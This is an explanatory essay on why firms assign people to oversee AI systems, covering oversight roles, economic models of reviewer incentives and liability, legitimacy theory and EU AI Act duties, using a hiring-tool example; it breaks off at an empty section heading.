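# Why Companies Put People in Charge of AI Systems, and Who Inside Them Answers for the Results

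## What human oversight of AI involves, and who can be held responsible

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person who can understand, check, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. Examples include a radiologist who corrects a machine-drafted report and a bank clerk who reviews loans that a program has marked for refusal. Some laws require oversight, including the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk. Firms also have their own reasons to pay someone to do it, and several hold even if that person never catches a mistake.

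Hiring is a useful example of how the work is divided. Suppose a company gets 300 applications for a job and buys a tool that scores and ranks them. The tool marks the lower-ranked applicants for rejection, a recruiter approves the rejections, and the emails go out. Four parties contribute to each email.

| Role | In the example | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (EU law says "provider") | The software firm that built the tool and supplies it | The tool's design, training data and test results, but usually not one customer's applicants | The tool itself, for every customer |
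| Deployer | The company that is hiring | Its own applicants and how its hires turn out, but seldom the tool's inner workings | The cutoff score, the staffing, whether to use the tool at all |
| System owner | The named manager who approved the tool's use, say the head of recruitment | Overall figures, and complaints if someone passes them on | Whether the tool keeps running, and on what terms |
| Reviewer | The recruiter | One applicant's file and score at a time | That applicant's result |

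Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hypothetical case very close to this one. A system transcribes recorded interview answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more so for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager sees warnings about audio quality and transcription errors for individual applicants and can ignore their scores. A technician monitors a dashboard of scores across groups of applicants and can stop the scoring altogether. A compliance officer judges whether problems colleagues report amount to unfairness and can also stop the scoring.

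The hiring manager, who reviews files one at a time, may never notice that non-native speakers score lower as a group. The technician can see that pattern but doesn't know that one of those applicants was the best candidate of the week. Each depends on the other to share what they know. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles, they found a risk that having two designated overseers would dilute responsibility.

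### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A recruiter who must approve each rejection before the email is sent is *in the loop*. If the emails went out automatically while she watched and could stop them, she would be *on the loop*. Someone *in command* decides what the tool is for, sets its limits, reviews its overall results and can withdraw it. In this example, that is mostly the system owner.

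Writers do not use the terms for human oversight consistently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for roughly the position of command. At a London conference in September 2026, reported by Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "in command" for an arrangement in which the system takes no binding action without a person's sign-off, which most writers would call "in the loop". Comparing two firms' policies therefore means comparing what the person does under each, not the labels.

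Each position has different weaknesses, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Watching from outside preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Review from above can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The paper proposes combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval only for decisions above a certain value or those affecting vulnerable people.

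On a stricter view, being in the loop is not oversight at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, distinguishes a person in the loop, who is a necessary step in producing the output, from a person on the loop, who stands outside the process and can correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this distinction and concludes that a person who approves as a matter of routine is a gate in the process and provides no oversight. By that definition, the recruiter does not oversee the tool merely because rejections need her approval. Everyday usage is looser, and most laws and company policies count her approval as oversight, but the point about routine is a good one under either definition.

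Oversight is one part of managing AI, which covers deciding what a system may do, who supervises it and who can withdraw it. Management also includes choosing the tool, setting the cutoff and deciding that a recruiter should clear 300 files before lunch. Researchers disagree about what counts as oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) leaves engineering decisions and the monitoring of system performance outside oversight proper, whereas Gaube and colleagues include the designer who notices a drift in results and retrains the model.

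AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a sequence of actions with little or no approval of each step, blur the border further. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and looking at monthly patterns would miss a single indiscreet reply. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. They call this oversight, but in a company it would look a good deal like management, and different people might write the rules and read the logs.

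### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

Suppose a strong applicant with a bad microphone gets a low score and is rejected. The recruiter was responsible for the task, since reviewing rejections was her job. The system owner may be accountable, meaning he has a duty to explain and justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences. In this case he has to tell the directors how it happened, although he never opened the file. The company would most likely be liable, meaning it has a legal duty to pay for or otherwise answer for the harm, and under some laws it can be liable even when nobody on the staff was careless. People can blame anyone involved, but they will probably direct much of the blame at the recruiter because her name is at the bottom of the email.

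A person can hold any one of these without the others. The recruiter had the task, but she did not choose the tool or the cutoff and cannot justify either. The system owner answers for a decision he did not make. The developer may have none of the four toward the applicant, even if its choice of transcription software caused most of the harm. The law article *Humans Outside the Loop* identifies contractual limits on liability as one of the things that distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products cause.

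Baum and colleagues distinguish the duties a role brings beforehand from the answerability it brings afterwards, which helps clarify the system owner's position. The duties are to set sensible limits and revise them when the logs show problems. What they call strict moral answerability holds regardless of fault, because the person had the opportunity to take precautions. They write about AI agents, but the distinction applies here too. A head of recruitment who did everything properly deserves no blame for the lost applicant and may owe no money, but he still owes an explanation.

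### Why a firm puts a person there

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. The person may correct the system, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or answer for the result. The person may also serve as a sign that someone has acted on the risks, slow the process down, keep a job that automation would otherwise remove, or link the system to its users. The list is illustrative, and one person often fills several roles. Firms' motives overlap with those of lawmakers, but firms also have some that no lawmaker would state publicly.

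The reason companies most readily give for human oversight is to catch errors. These include plain mistakes, results that are right on average but wrong for a particular applicant, and biases in the data. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that flagged people for fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of those findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. Crootof and colleagues rightly present the case as a warning against leaving people out, but reviewers may have received different cases from the ones the system handled alone, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Human review was also a poor safeguard, since 44 percent of the accusations that reviewers let through were wrong.

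Having a person involved may also reassure customers or, in hiring, applicants. An empirical study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it. It mattered far more to them, however, whether the data had been gathered for that decision or aggregated by a third party. If the same is true of hiring, a firm that advertises its human reviewers is addressing a smaller concern than where its data comes from.

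Justification is closely related to reassurance. A rejected applicant may want to know the reasons, and a recruiter can explain them in a way that a score of 41 does not. If she understands how the tool reached 41, the applicant can learn from her explanation and contest it. Otherwise, she is coming up with a rationale after the fact, and the applicant can't easily tell the difference.

The law can also lead firms to assign people to oversee AI systems, either by requiring oversight or by placing burdens on decisions made without human involvement, which firms then try to avoid. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, places extra obligations on "solely automated" decisions with significant effects. Some scholars read "solely" so literally that even a nominal human reviewer would take a company outside the rule, but official guidance from 2018 says that a token gesture does not count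 and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. American medical law, as it stood in 2023, offered a similar exemption. Software that supported a clinician's judgment could avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, its makers intended the clinician to be able to review the basis of its advice independently. The team behind Duke University's sepsis alert system worked closely with officials to make sure that it qualified for this exemption.

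Companies can also have an incentive to leave people out. Crootof and colleagues report that YouTube purportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would raise the expectation of a costly legal analysis of fair use. Speed and cost also favor automation wherever the law has no rule on human involvement.

The least attractive reason to put a person in charge is to have someone to blame. When liability falls on whoever was involved at the moment of decision, a system's designers benefit from having a person there, and they benefit just as much if that person has no effective way to change the outcome. Although Crootof and colleagues call the law here uncertain, a doctor who follows a wrong automated diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the tool's developer. IDx-DR is one of the few systems that make a diagnosis without a clinician, and its developer carries malpractice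 insurance for this reason. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. In the hiring example, the recruiter probably does not save her employer from paying, but her involvement gives it someone to blame and lets the developer argue that its tool only made a suggestion.

The kind of recruiter a company needs depends on which of these motives it has. A company that wants fewer wrongful rejections needs a recruiter who can find them, but one that wants to stay out of a legal category, or to have a name on the decision, may accept a recruiter without that skill.

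### What effective oversight requires

To reduce errors, a reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and a motive to use them. Sterz and colleagues reach much the same list from philosophy, by asking what must be true of a person who reliably reduces risk. That person must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation and the remedies (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

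For the recruiter, authority means that her "no" stops the email. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's objections by default. The information she needs includes the interview itself and the audio warning, because she cannot check a score on its own. Competence includes knowing that bad audio lowers scores. She also needs time, and reviewing 300 files in an hour leaves 12 seconds for each. Attention matters too, since a job can be so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders. On motive, Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, which put a recruiter at a disadvantage whenever she acts on a doubt.

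Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer has too little time, information or authority to change outcomes. A 99 percent approval rate does not prove that oversight is nominal, because a careful recruiter would nearly always agree with a good tool. Her oversight is nominal if she would also have approved the tool's bad rejections.

These conditions also bear on responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. On this account, a recruiter who could have caught the mistake but did not care is responsible, though ineffective. If she had only 12 seconds and a bare score, she is still ineffective but not responsible, whatever her job description says. Crootof and colleagues reach a similar test from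 law, under which a person might legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Overseers seem to sense this difference themselves. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Courts and employers do not have to follow these accounts, and people can be held liable even if they meet none of the conditions.

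Even under good conditions, reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with less checking than it warrants. This is a habit of the reviewer, unlike nominal oversight, which is a defect in how the review is set up, though a rushed setup surely encourages the habit. People also make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs. The idea of human oversight is itself awkward because firms often buy these systems expecting them to outperform people, then ask people to catch their errors, a point Crootof and colleagues take from earlier critics.

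No single kind of evidence fully shows how human oversight and responsibility work in practice. Economic theory can show when checking is worthwhile, given assumptions about the costs of checking and of errors. Statutes and contracts show who owes what on paper. Experimenters can plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, though participants seldom have a real job at stake or a real backlog. Surveys and interviews record what firms and their staff report, which may make them look better than they are. Operating records come closest to daily work, but companies mostly choose which ones to release. Court rulings and accident investigations show who paid and who was blamed, but only in the unusual cases that went badly enough to reach a court or an investigator. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models also publish documents on who inside them can hold back a release,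 though these are mainly evidence of policy rather than practice.

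## Theory: when a firm gains from paying people to check AI

To an economist, a human check is something a firm buys. The firm pays for a reviewer's time, and in return some errors never reach a customer. The check is worth buying when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to approve supplier invoices. The system wrongly approves 2 percent of them, each wrong approval costs the company $500 on average, and a clerk who checks an invoice catches half of the mistakes. Each check saves an average of 2% × 50% × $500 = $5. If the clerk's time costs $3 per invoice, the company gains $2. If a better version of the system wrongly approves only 0.5 percent of invoices and the clerk still catches half of the mistakes, each check saves $1.25 but still costs $3. With these numbers, the company loses money by checking every invoice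 once the error rate drops below 1.2 percent.

The rule overstates the value of the clerk's review because people also overturn correct outputs. If she wrongly blocks 1 percent of the good invoices, and each wrong block also costs $500, these mistakes cost an average of $4.90 per invoice (98% × 1% × $500), which is nearly everything she saves. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a model by Zhong in which each member of a decision chain may either fix an existing error or add a new one. It also cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than combinations of AI and people. In a case like that, review would lose money even if the reviewer were unpaid.

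A low average error rate can hide a group of invoices that are still worth checking. Suppose the improved system makes errors on 0.5 percent of invoices overall, but four-fifths of those errors are in the tenth of invoices that use foreign currencies. Its error rate on those is 4 percent, so checking one is worth $10, while checking any other invoice is worth about 28 cents. A company that knows this can keep a profitable review of foreign-currency invoices and end routine review of the rest. It still needs to check a small random sample of all invoices, because otherwise it can't tell whether the error rate is still 0.5 percent.

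The company also counts only the losses it bears itself. When a hiring tool rejects a strong applicant, she loses a job, while the employer loses only the difference in value between her and the next-best candidate, and will probably never find out. An employer can therefore apply the rule correctly and still skip a check that would be well worth having if it counted her loss too.

### Why better AI makes careful reviewers more expensive

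The break-even rule takes the clerk's catch rate as given, but that rate depends on how hard she looks. She chooses her level of effort, and her employer can't easily observe it. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this problem gets worse as AI improves. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right too, so she can expect to earn pay tied to correct results without checking.

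Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a version simple enough to work by hand. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and when the AI is wrong she notices with probability e, so e = 0.5 means that she catches half of the errors. Effort costs her e²/2, which makes each extra bit of care more expensive than the last. The final output is correct unless the AI errs and she misses it. If her employer pays her R for every correct output, her expected gain is

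R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her cost of effort at the rate e. She increases her effort until the two rates are equal, so e = Rp.

To get her to catch half of the errors, the firm must set R so that Rp = 0.5. R must therefore be 5 when the AI errs 10 percent of the time and 50 when it errs 1 percent of the time. She collects R on almost every output, so her expected pay per output rises from 4.75 to 49.75, while her effort costs her 0.125 in both cases. Suppose a missed error costs the firm 100 in the same units. At a 1 percent error rate, her checking saves the firm 0.5 per output and costs her 0.125 in effort, so it is worth doing. The firm still won't hire her to do it, because it would have to pay her 49.75 per output to save 0.5.

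Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, lists three options for a firm in this position in a partly AI-generated summary of Bastani and Cachon's work. The firm can hold off on the better tool, let it run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends tools that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, and the formula supports this. If a clerk checks every invoice, where the error rate is 0.5 percent, getting half-effort from her takes a reward of 100 each. If she checks only the foreign-currency invoices, where the rate is 4 percent, it takes 12.5.

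The same effect appears in finance. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer must pay more to keep him working properly.

Yin and colleagues prove that cleverer bonuses do not remove the problem. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, and the reviewer is neutral about risk, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort wanted. They then allow any pay rule based on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target, random spot checks and agreement with a second reviewer. The floor becomes

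expected pay ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)),

where μ converts money into the reviewer's satisfaction. For a risk-neutral reviewer this is just C log(1/p), which grows far more slowly than C/p. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent multiplies 1/p by ten but only doubles log(1/p). It still has no upper limit. Spot checks fail for a simple reason: an output picked at random is almost certainly correct whether or not the reviewer read it.

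This general bound applies only to a single pay rule that must sustain effort at every possible error rate. A firm that knows its tool's error rate can write a rule for that rate alone. At 1 percent, it could pay about 82 if all 100 outputs in a batch are correct and nothing otherwise. The reviewer again chooses e = 0.5, and her expected pay of 49.75 now covers 100 outputs instead of one, though I doubt many people would sign that contract.

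A reviewer who worked exactly as hard as agreed would still earn nothing on about four batches in ten. The firm would also have to find out whether each of the 100 outputs was correct, which is the job it hired her to do. The batch has to grow as the AI improves.

### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose deliberately adding errors so that they are common again. With some probability ρ, the system shows the reviewer a wrong output for which her employer already knows the right answer, and she earns a bonus b if she corrects it. They call this a sentinel task, though "seeded error" is a plainer name. Her expected bonus per output is ρbe, so under the same effort cost she chooses e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If the firm seeds 5 percent of outputs and pays a bonus of 10, she chooses e = 0.5 whether the AI errs one time in ten or one time in ten thousand. Because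 she can't tell the seeded errors from the rest, she checks the real outputs just as carefully. The expected bonus is 0.25 per output, compared with 49.75 under the simple reward.

Besides the bonus, the firm must pay to create the seeded errors, a cost that Yin and colleagues include in their budget. The reviewer also now spends one item in twenty on a made-up case, and someone has to keep the seeded errors she misses, half of them at this effort level, from reaching customers. Seeding does not change the value of a check. With a loss of 100 per missed error, half-effort review saves only 0.25 per output once the AI's error rate falls to 0.5 percent, and the bonus alone costs that much. Below that rate, the firm can still get careful review but has no financial reason to do so.

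The scheme also depends on reviewers not recognising the seeded errors, though reviewers who can only guess which items are seeded still have a reason to look. Yin and colleagues prefer to reuse genuine past mistakes because these have no telltale pattern. But a firm needs a stock of them, and mistakes collected from last year's version of the AI may not resemble those the current version makes. Altering good outputs is easier to do in bulk but takes more care. If a number is changed too little, a diligent reviewer may reasonably accept it, and if it is changed too much, she will notice at a glance. Hiding the seeds matters less in work such as proofreading, where errors are hard to find but easy to fix.

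Yin and colleagues report that their full method, which also chooses which items to send for review, matched the statistical precision of the alternatives with roughly 80 percent less budget on a post-election survey and 70 percent less on a protein dataset. The reviewers in these tests exert whatever effort the formula gives, so a firm could expect these savings if its reviewers behaved as the theory assumes. Finding out how real reviewers respond to incentives requires experiments.

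### Reviewers with something to lose

The reviewer in this theory cares only about pay and effort. A radiologist also cares about her licence, her reputation and her patients. If a missed error would leave her worse off by S, through lawsuits, lost promotions or guilt, she chooses effort e = pS even without a bonus. At a 1 percent error rate, S = 50 therefore leads her to exert half effort.

A fine would work the same way. Yin and colleagues assume that pay cannot be negative, which accounts for much of the expense. The simple reward is so expensive because the firm also pays it on the 99 percent of outputs that were right anyway. A firm that could instead fine the reviewer 50 for each missed error would collect 0.25 per output on average, and a base fee of 0.375 would cover both the fines and her effort. Few employees would accept a fine more than a hundred times their fee, but professional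 liability can expose a doctor or lawyer to a similar risk.

Personal stakes still motivate less effort as the AI improves, because they only matter when it fails. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the radiologist with a stake of 50 chooses e = 0.05, and she would need a stake of 500 to stay at half-effort. A sense of duty about the checking itself is more durable, because someone who would be ashamed to sign an unread scan, even one that turned out to be fine, has a motive that does not shrink with the error rate. Knowledge at Wharton reports that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That follows for norms about results, but the theory does not establish how well norms about conduct can sustain attention. Career concerns can also work against checking if managers promote the people who clear the most files.

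*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives the worker a personal stake from the start and still finds that careful work can collapse. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI unchecked, or give it to the AI and check the result. In the paper's illustrative figures, she succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65 percent. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 and loses 12.

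A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors gets 4.5 minus the cost of her labor if she works by hand, and 3.1 if she delegates without checking. If her labor costs 1.3, she does everything by hand. If it costs 1.5, she delegates everything, which leaves her 0.1 better off and her employer 2.15 worse off. She has no reason to delegate only part of the work, because her gain from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates. Huang and colleagues conclude that failures of accountability can appear suddenly, without any bias or misjudgment by the worker. AI makes people who are good at spotting its errors more valuable to their employers and can make others less valuable, which suggests hiring reviewers for that skill rather than for speed at the original task.

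An employer may also stop paying for care. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) study jobs in which AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds and casual work succeeds with probability q. If the worker is paid only on success, the wage that makes care worthwhile must be at least the extra effort care takes, valued in money, divided by 1 − q.

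Suppose success is worth 100 to an employer. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker 10 in effort, while casual work succeeds 80 percent of the time and costs him 6. He has no better offer elsewhere. The employer must pay 20 to get careful work, which leaves it 80. Casual work would pay 6 and leave the employer 74 on average, so it chooses careful work. AI then cuts the two effort costs to 9 and 3. The wage for careful work rises to 30, which leaves the employer 70, while casual work now pays 3 and leaves it 77 on average, so it switches to casual work. The employer earns less than it did before AI and the worker loses his surplus of 10, even though careful work would still create more total value. Fahn and colleagues write about jobs in general, but the result fits reviewing well. A firm could keep a reviewer on the payroll and stop paying for careful review without anyone intending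 to deceive.

### Who should bear the loss

Liability rules determine whose losses enter the break-even calculation. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares a rule that makes the AI's operator pay for harm to third parties with one that makes its developer pay. The operator is an expert, such as a surgeon, who chooses between a safe treatment and a riskier one that benefits her more but sometimes harms the patient. An AI system advises her, but its advice is sometimes a hallucination, no better than a coin toss. She can spend time and effort on a check that catches some of these hallucinations.

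An operator who is liable for harm checks the AI's advice only when the AI is moderately accurate. With the values De Chiara and colleagues use in one illustration, a liable surgeon checks favorable advice when the AI is right between about 57 and 95 percent of the time. Below that range she ignores the advice and chooses the safe option, and above it she follows the advice without checking. If the developer is liable instead, she follows all favorable advice without checking, because the developer would pay for any harm. She may still check if the expected damage to her reputation exceeds what she gains from the risky treatment, sometimes more often than is efficient.

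Buyers cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so investing more does not let it charge a higher price. If operators are liable, the developer has no reason to invest at all. If the developer is liable, it invests to reduce the damages it expects to pay. While the AI is mediocre, the checking that operator liability produces can be worth more than the accuracy that developer liability produces. Once the AI is so good that operators would barely check even if they were liable, developer liability is better. On this account, a country that chose the right rule for today's systems might need to change it as they improve.

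Good reviewers can lead a developer to build a less accurate AI. If operators catch 80 percent of hallucinations, a liable developer gains 80 percent less from improving accuracy, so it invests less in it, sometimes less than is efficient.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the operator escapes liability by checking. This rule encourages checks, including some that are pointless. A surgeon may check even when she would choose the same low-risk treatment whatever the check revealed, because a clean result moves the liability to the developer, while a detected hallucination leaves it with her. The worse she is at finding hallucinations, the more attractive the check becomes. Nominal oversight is rational in this case, and a court that asks only whether someone checked would reward it.

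Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, start from the opposite result, that making users fully liable is best for everyone if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Users then take the right amount of care because they bear the whole loss, and they pay more for a more accurate tool, which gives the developer a reason to build one. De Chiara and colleagues agree that operator liability works best if accuracy is visible, but the two groups disagree about whether buyers can tell how good a tool is. A bank can probably tell by testing a credit model on ten years of its own loans, but a small law office with a chatbot subscription probably can't.

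A user who overrates the AI has too little motive to make an effort. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, that effort goes into something the AI does not predict, such as whether a patient would benefit from treatment if the diagnosis is right, and it depends on how often the user thinks the AI is wrong. If the AI errs 10 percent of the time and she believes it errs 5 percent of the time, her motive is half what it should be. Her motive is also halved if the AI errs 1 percent of the time and she believes 0.5 percent, so a small amount of overconfidence matters most with the most reliable tools.

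Moving some liability to the developer can help, but the user then bears less of the loss and so takes even less care. The benefit, if any, comes from changing how much the developer invests in accuracy. The developer profits from the user's overconfidence by investing too much if the user's confidence rises faster than the tool's actual accuracy, and too little if it rises more slowly. Sharing liability reduces overinvestment, and the user takes more care with a somewhat less accurate tool. Where the developer invests too little, sharing liability may improve matters or make them worse. The best split depends on how much users overrate a particular tool, which few courts or legislators could know.

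Both models assume that the user is one person who checks the AI's work and pays any damages. In a company, an employee usually does the checking and the firm pays the damages. Liability gives the firm a reason to want careful review, but the firm still has to give the employee a reason to be careful. Both models also assume that whoever is liable can afford to pay, and they omit the contracts and insurance that companies use to shift losses.

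### Oversight as a way to look responsible

Sociologists have an older explanation, which holds even if no reviewer ever catches an error. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures because the people they depend on consider them proper. A school or hospital with the expected offices and procedures looks legitimate, which helps it attract money and survive. The structures may fit the daily work badly, so the organisation keeps the two apart and avoids inspecting the results too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

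Lauren Edelman applied similar reasoning to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned employers from discriminating but was vague about what compliance required. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed visible effort but left managers much of their discretion. In later work, Edelman argued that judges came to treat such offices and policies as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped define the law that governed them.

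A company that announces a human reviewer for every AI decision could be doing the same thing. Economists would call it a waste of money to pay a recruiter who has 12 seconds per file, but on Meyer and Rowan's account it may be worthwhile because it gives the firm an answer for regulators, customers and its own board. A firm with this motive also has reason to avoid seeded errors, since they would produce a record of how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

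These writers studied schools, hospitals and employment law, so applying their ideas to AI is an inference. The account is also easy to overuse, because almost any weak safeguard can be called symbolic after the fact, even if it resulted from incompetence or a tight budget. A symbolic post can also become effective if the person who fills it takes the job seriously and has some support.

### What each theory predicts

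| Theory | Where oversight appears | How well firms staff it | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even rule | Where errors are frequent or expensive for the firm itself | Well enough to catch errors worth more than the review costs | Review shrinks to the riskiest cases, then stops |
| Contracting paradox | Where errors are common, or where the firm seeds them | Poorly if pay depends on accuracy alone, better with seeded errors | Careful reviewers cost more, so firms drop them, accept less care or avoid the better tool |
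| Job design (Fahn and colleagues) | In jobs that still carry responsibility for quality | Low pay and little care where passable work has become easy | Careful jobs give way to casual ones, even when care would create more value |
| Liability models | Where the operator pays for harm, has a reputation at stake or can escape liability by checking | With real care in the first two cases, perhaps for show in the third | Checking stops once the AI is accurate enough |
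| Legitimacy | Where regulators, customers or the press can see it | With titles and policies, but not necessarily time or authority | The post remains, whatever happens to the work |

Tools that outsiders never see are a better test of these theories than thin staffing, which all of them allow for in some cases. If firms carefully review invoice approvals when the losses are large, even though no law or customer requires it, the break-even rule explains this and legitimacy does not. Legitimacy would be the better explanation if firms assigned reviewers to public-facing decisions that cost them little but not to expensive internal ones. A firm that pays for error correction also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch, so whether it measures this is further evidence. The theories' predictions differ most clearly when a tool becomes very accurate. A firm that was buying error correction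 should cut the review or narrow it to risky cases, while a firm that was buying legitimacy should keep the reviewer and give her more files.

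## Laws that require a person to oversee AI decisions

A firm that gains nothing from a reviewer may still employ one because a law requires it, or because having a person involved exempts the firm from other legal duties. The recruiter who approves 300 rejections could be there for either reason. Statutes set out her employer's formal duties, but it might be able to meet them by doing very little.

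### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, with narrow exceptions. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the developer to design such a tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

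Overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so their extent is open to argument. For the interview-scoring tool, a screen that showed only a score of 41 and an "approve" button would be hard to defend. The developer would probably need to explain that bad audio lowers scores, mark the applicants affected, and make sure that rejecting a score stops the email.

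According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer, in this case the employer, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but it omits motive and does not mention time. A regulator could argue that a recruiter with 12 seconds per file lacks "support", but the employer could answer that the law sets no minimum time.

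The developer's instructions may settle that argument, because Article 26 also requires the employer to follow them. If the manual requires reviewers to play the recording whenever an audio warning appears, an employer that allows 12 seconds per file is in breach. If it only recommends review by a qualified person, almost any arrangement complies. Developers have a commercial reason to keep instructions vague, because demanding ones make a tool look expensive to run. But vague instructions also make it harder for developers to show that they met their own duty under Article 14.

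The duties reach the people in the hiring example as follows.

| Person | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| The developer's product team | Design the tool so that a recruiter can understand, override and stop it, and specify oversight measures for the customer |
| The hiring company | Assign capable overseers, follow the instructions, and tell applicants that it uses the tool |
| The head of recruitment (system owner) | Nothing by name, though someone must suspend the tool if it appears to present a serious risk, and inform the developer and the authorities |
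| The technician | Nothing by name, though someone must monitor the tool and keep the logs under the company's control for at least six months |
| The recruiter | Nothing by name, though she is the person her employer must train, support and give authority to |

The duties fall on companies, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking them. A company can therefore comply without deciding which manager answers for the tool, whereas some financial rules require a named person. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many deployers dismiss their duties under the Act as the vendor's job.

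The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, where Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. For a hiring tool, a technician who watches the scores and can stop the rejection emails might satisfy the Act. But that arrangement would cause the company problems under data protection law, because no person would take part in the individual rejections.

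Article 27 also requires a written impact assessment, but ordinary private employers do not have to do one. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* counts education, healthcare and housing as public services, so a private hospital that used the same scoring tool to hire nurses would probably have to do the assessment, while a furniture company would not. The hospital would have to identify who might be harmed, describe its human oversight and explain what it would do if things went wrong, then send the results to the regulator. It can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

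### When an employer takes on the developer's duties

An employer can become a "provider" without writing any code. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk tool, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the head of recruitment cancels the scoring tool and has staff rank the 300 applications with a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot's developer did not intend that use, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer must then meet a developer's obligations under Article 14 as well as its own under Article 26.

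Whether the developer intended the use depends largely on how it described the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would count as intending those uses too. Banning use for hiring in the terms of service does not help if the sales material promotes it. So the same act by the recruiter could leave the legal burden with the chatbot's developer or move it to her employer, depending on documents that she and her manager may not have read.

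When a provider's duties pass to another company, the original developer normally has to help that company meet them. It must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. The European Union spelled out these requirements in 2026 and made breaches punishable by fines. It also kept an exception for a developer that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. An employer that ignores such a restriction takes on all of a provider's duties but has no right under this article to the documents it would need to meet them.

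### Later deadlines and a weaker duty to train

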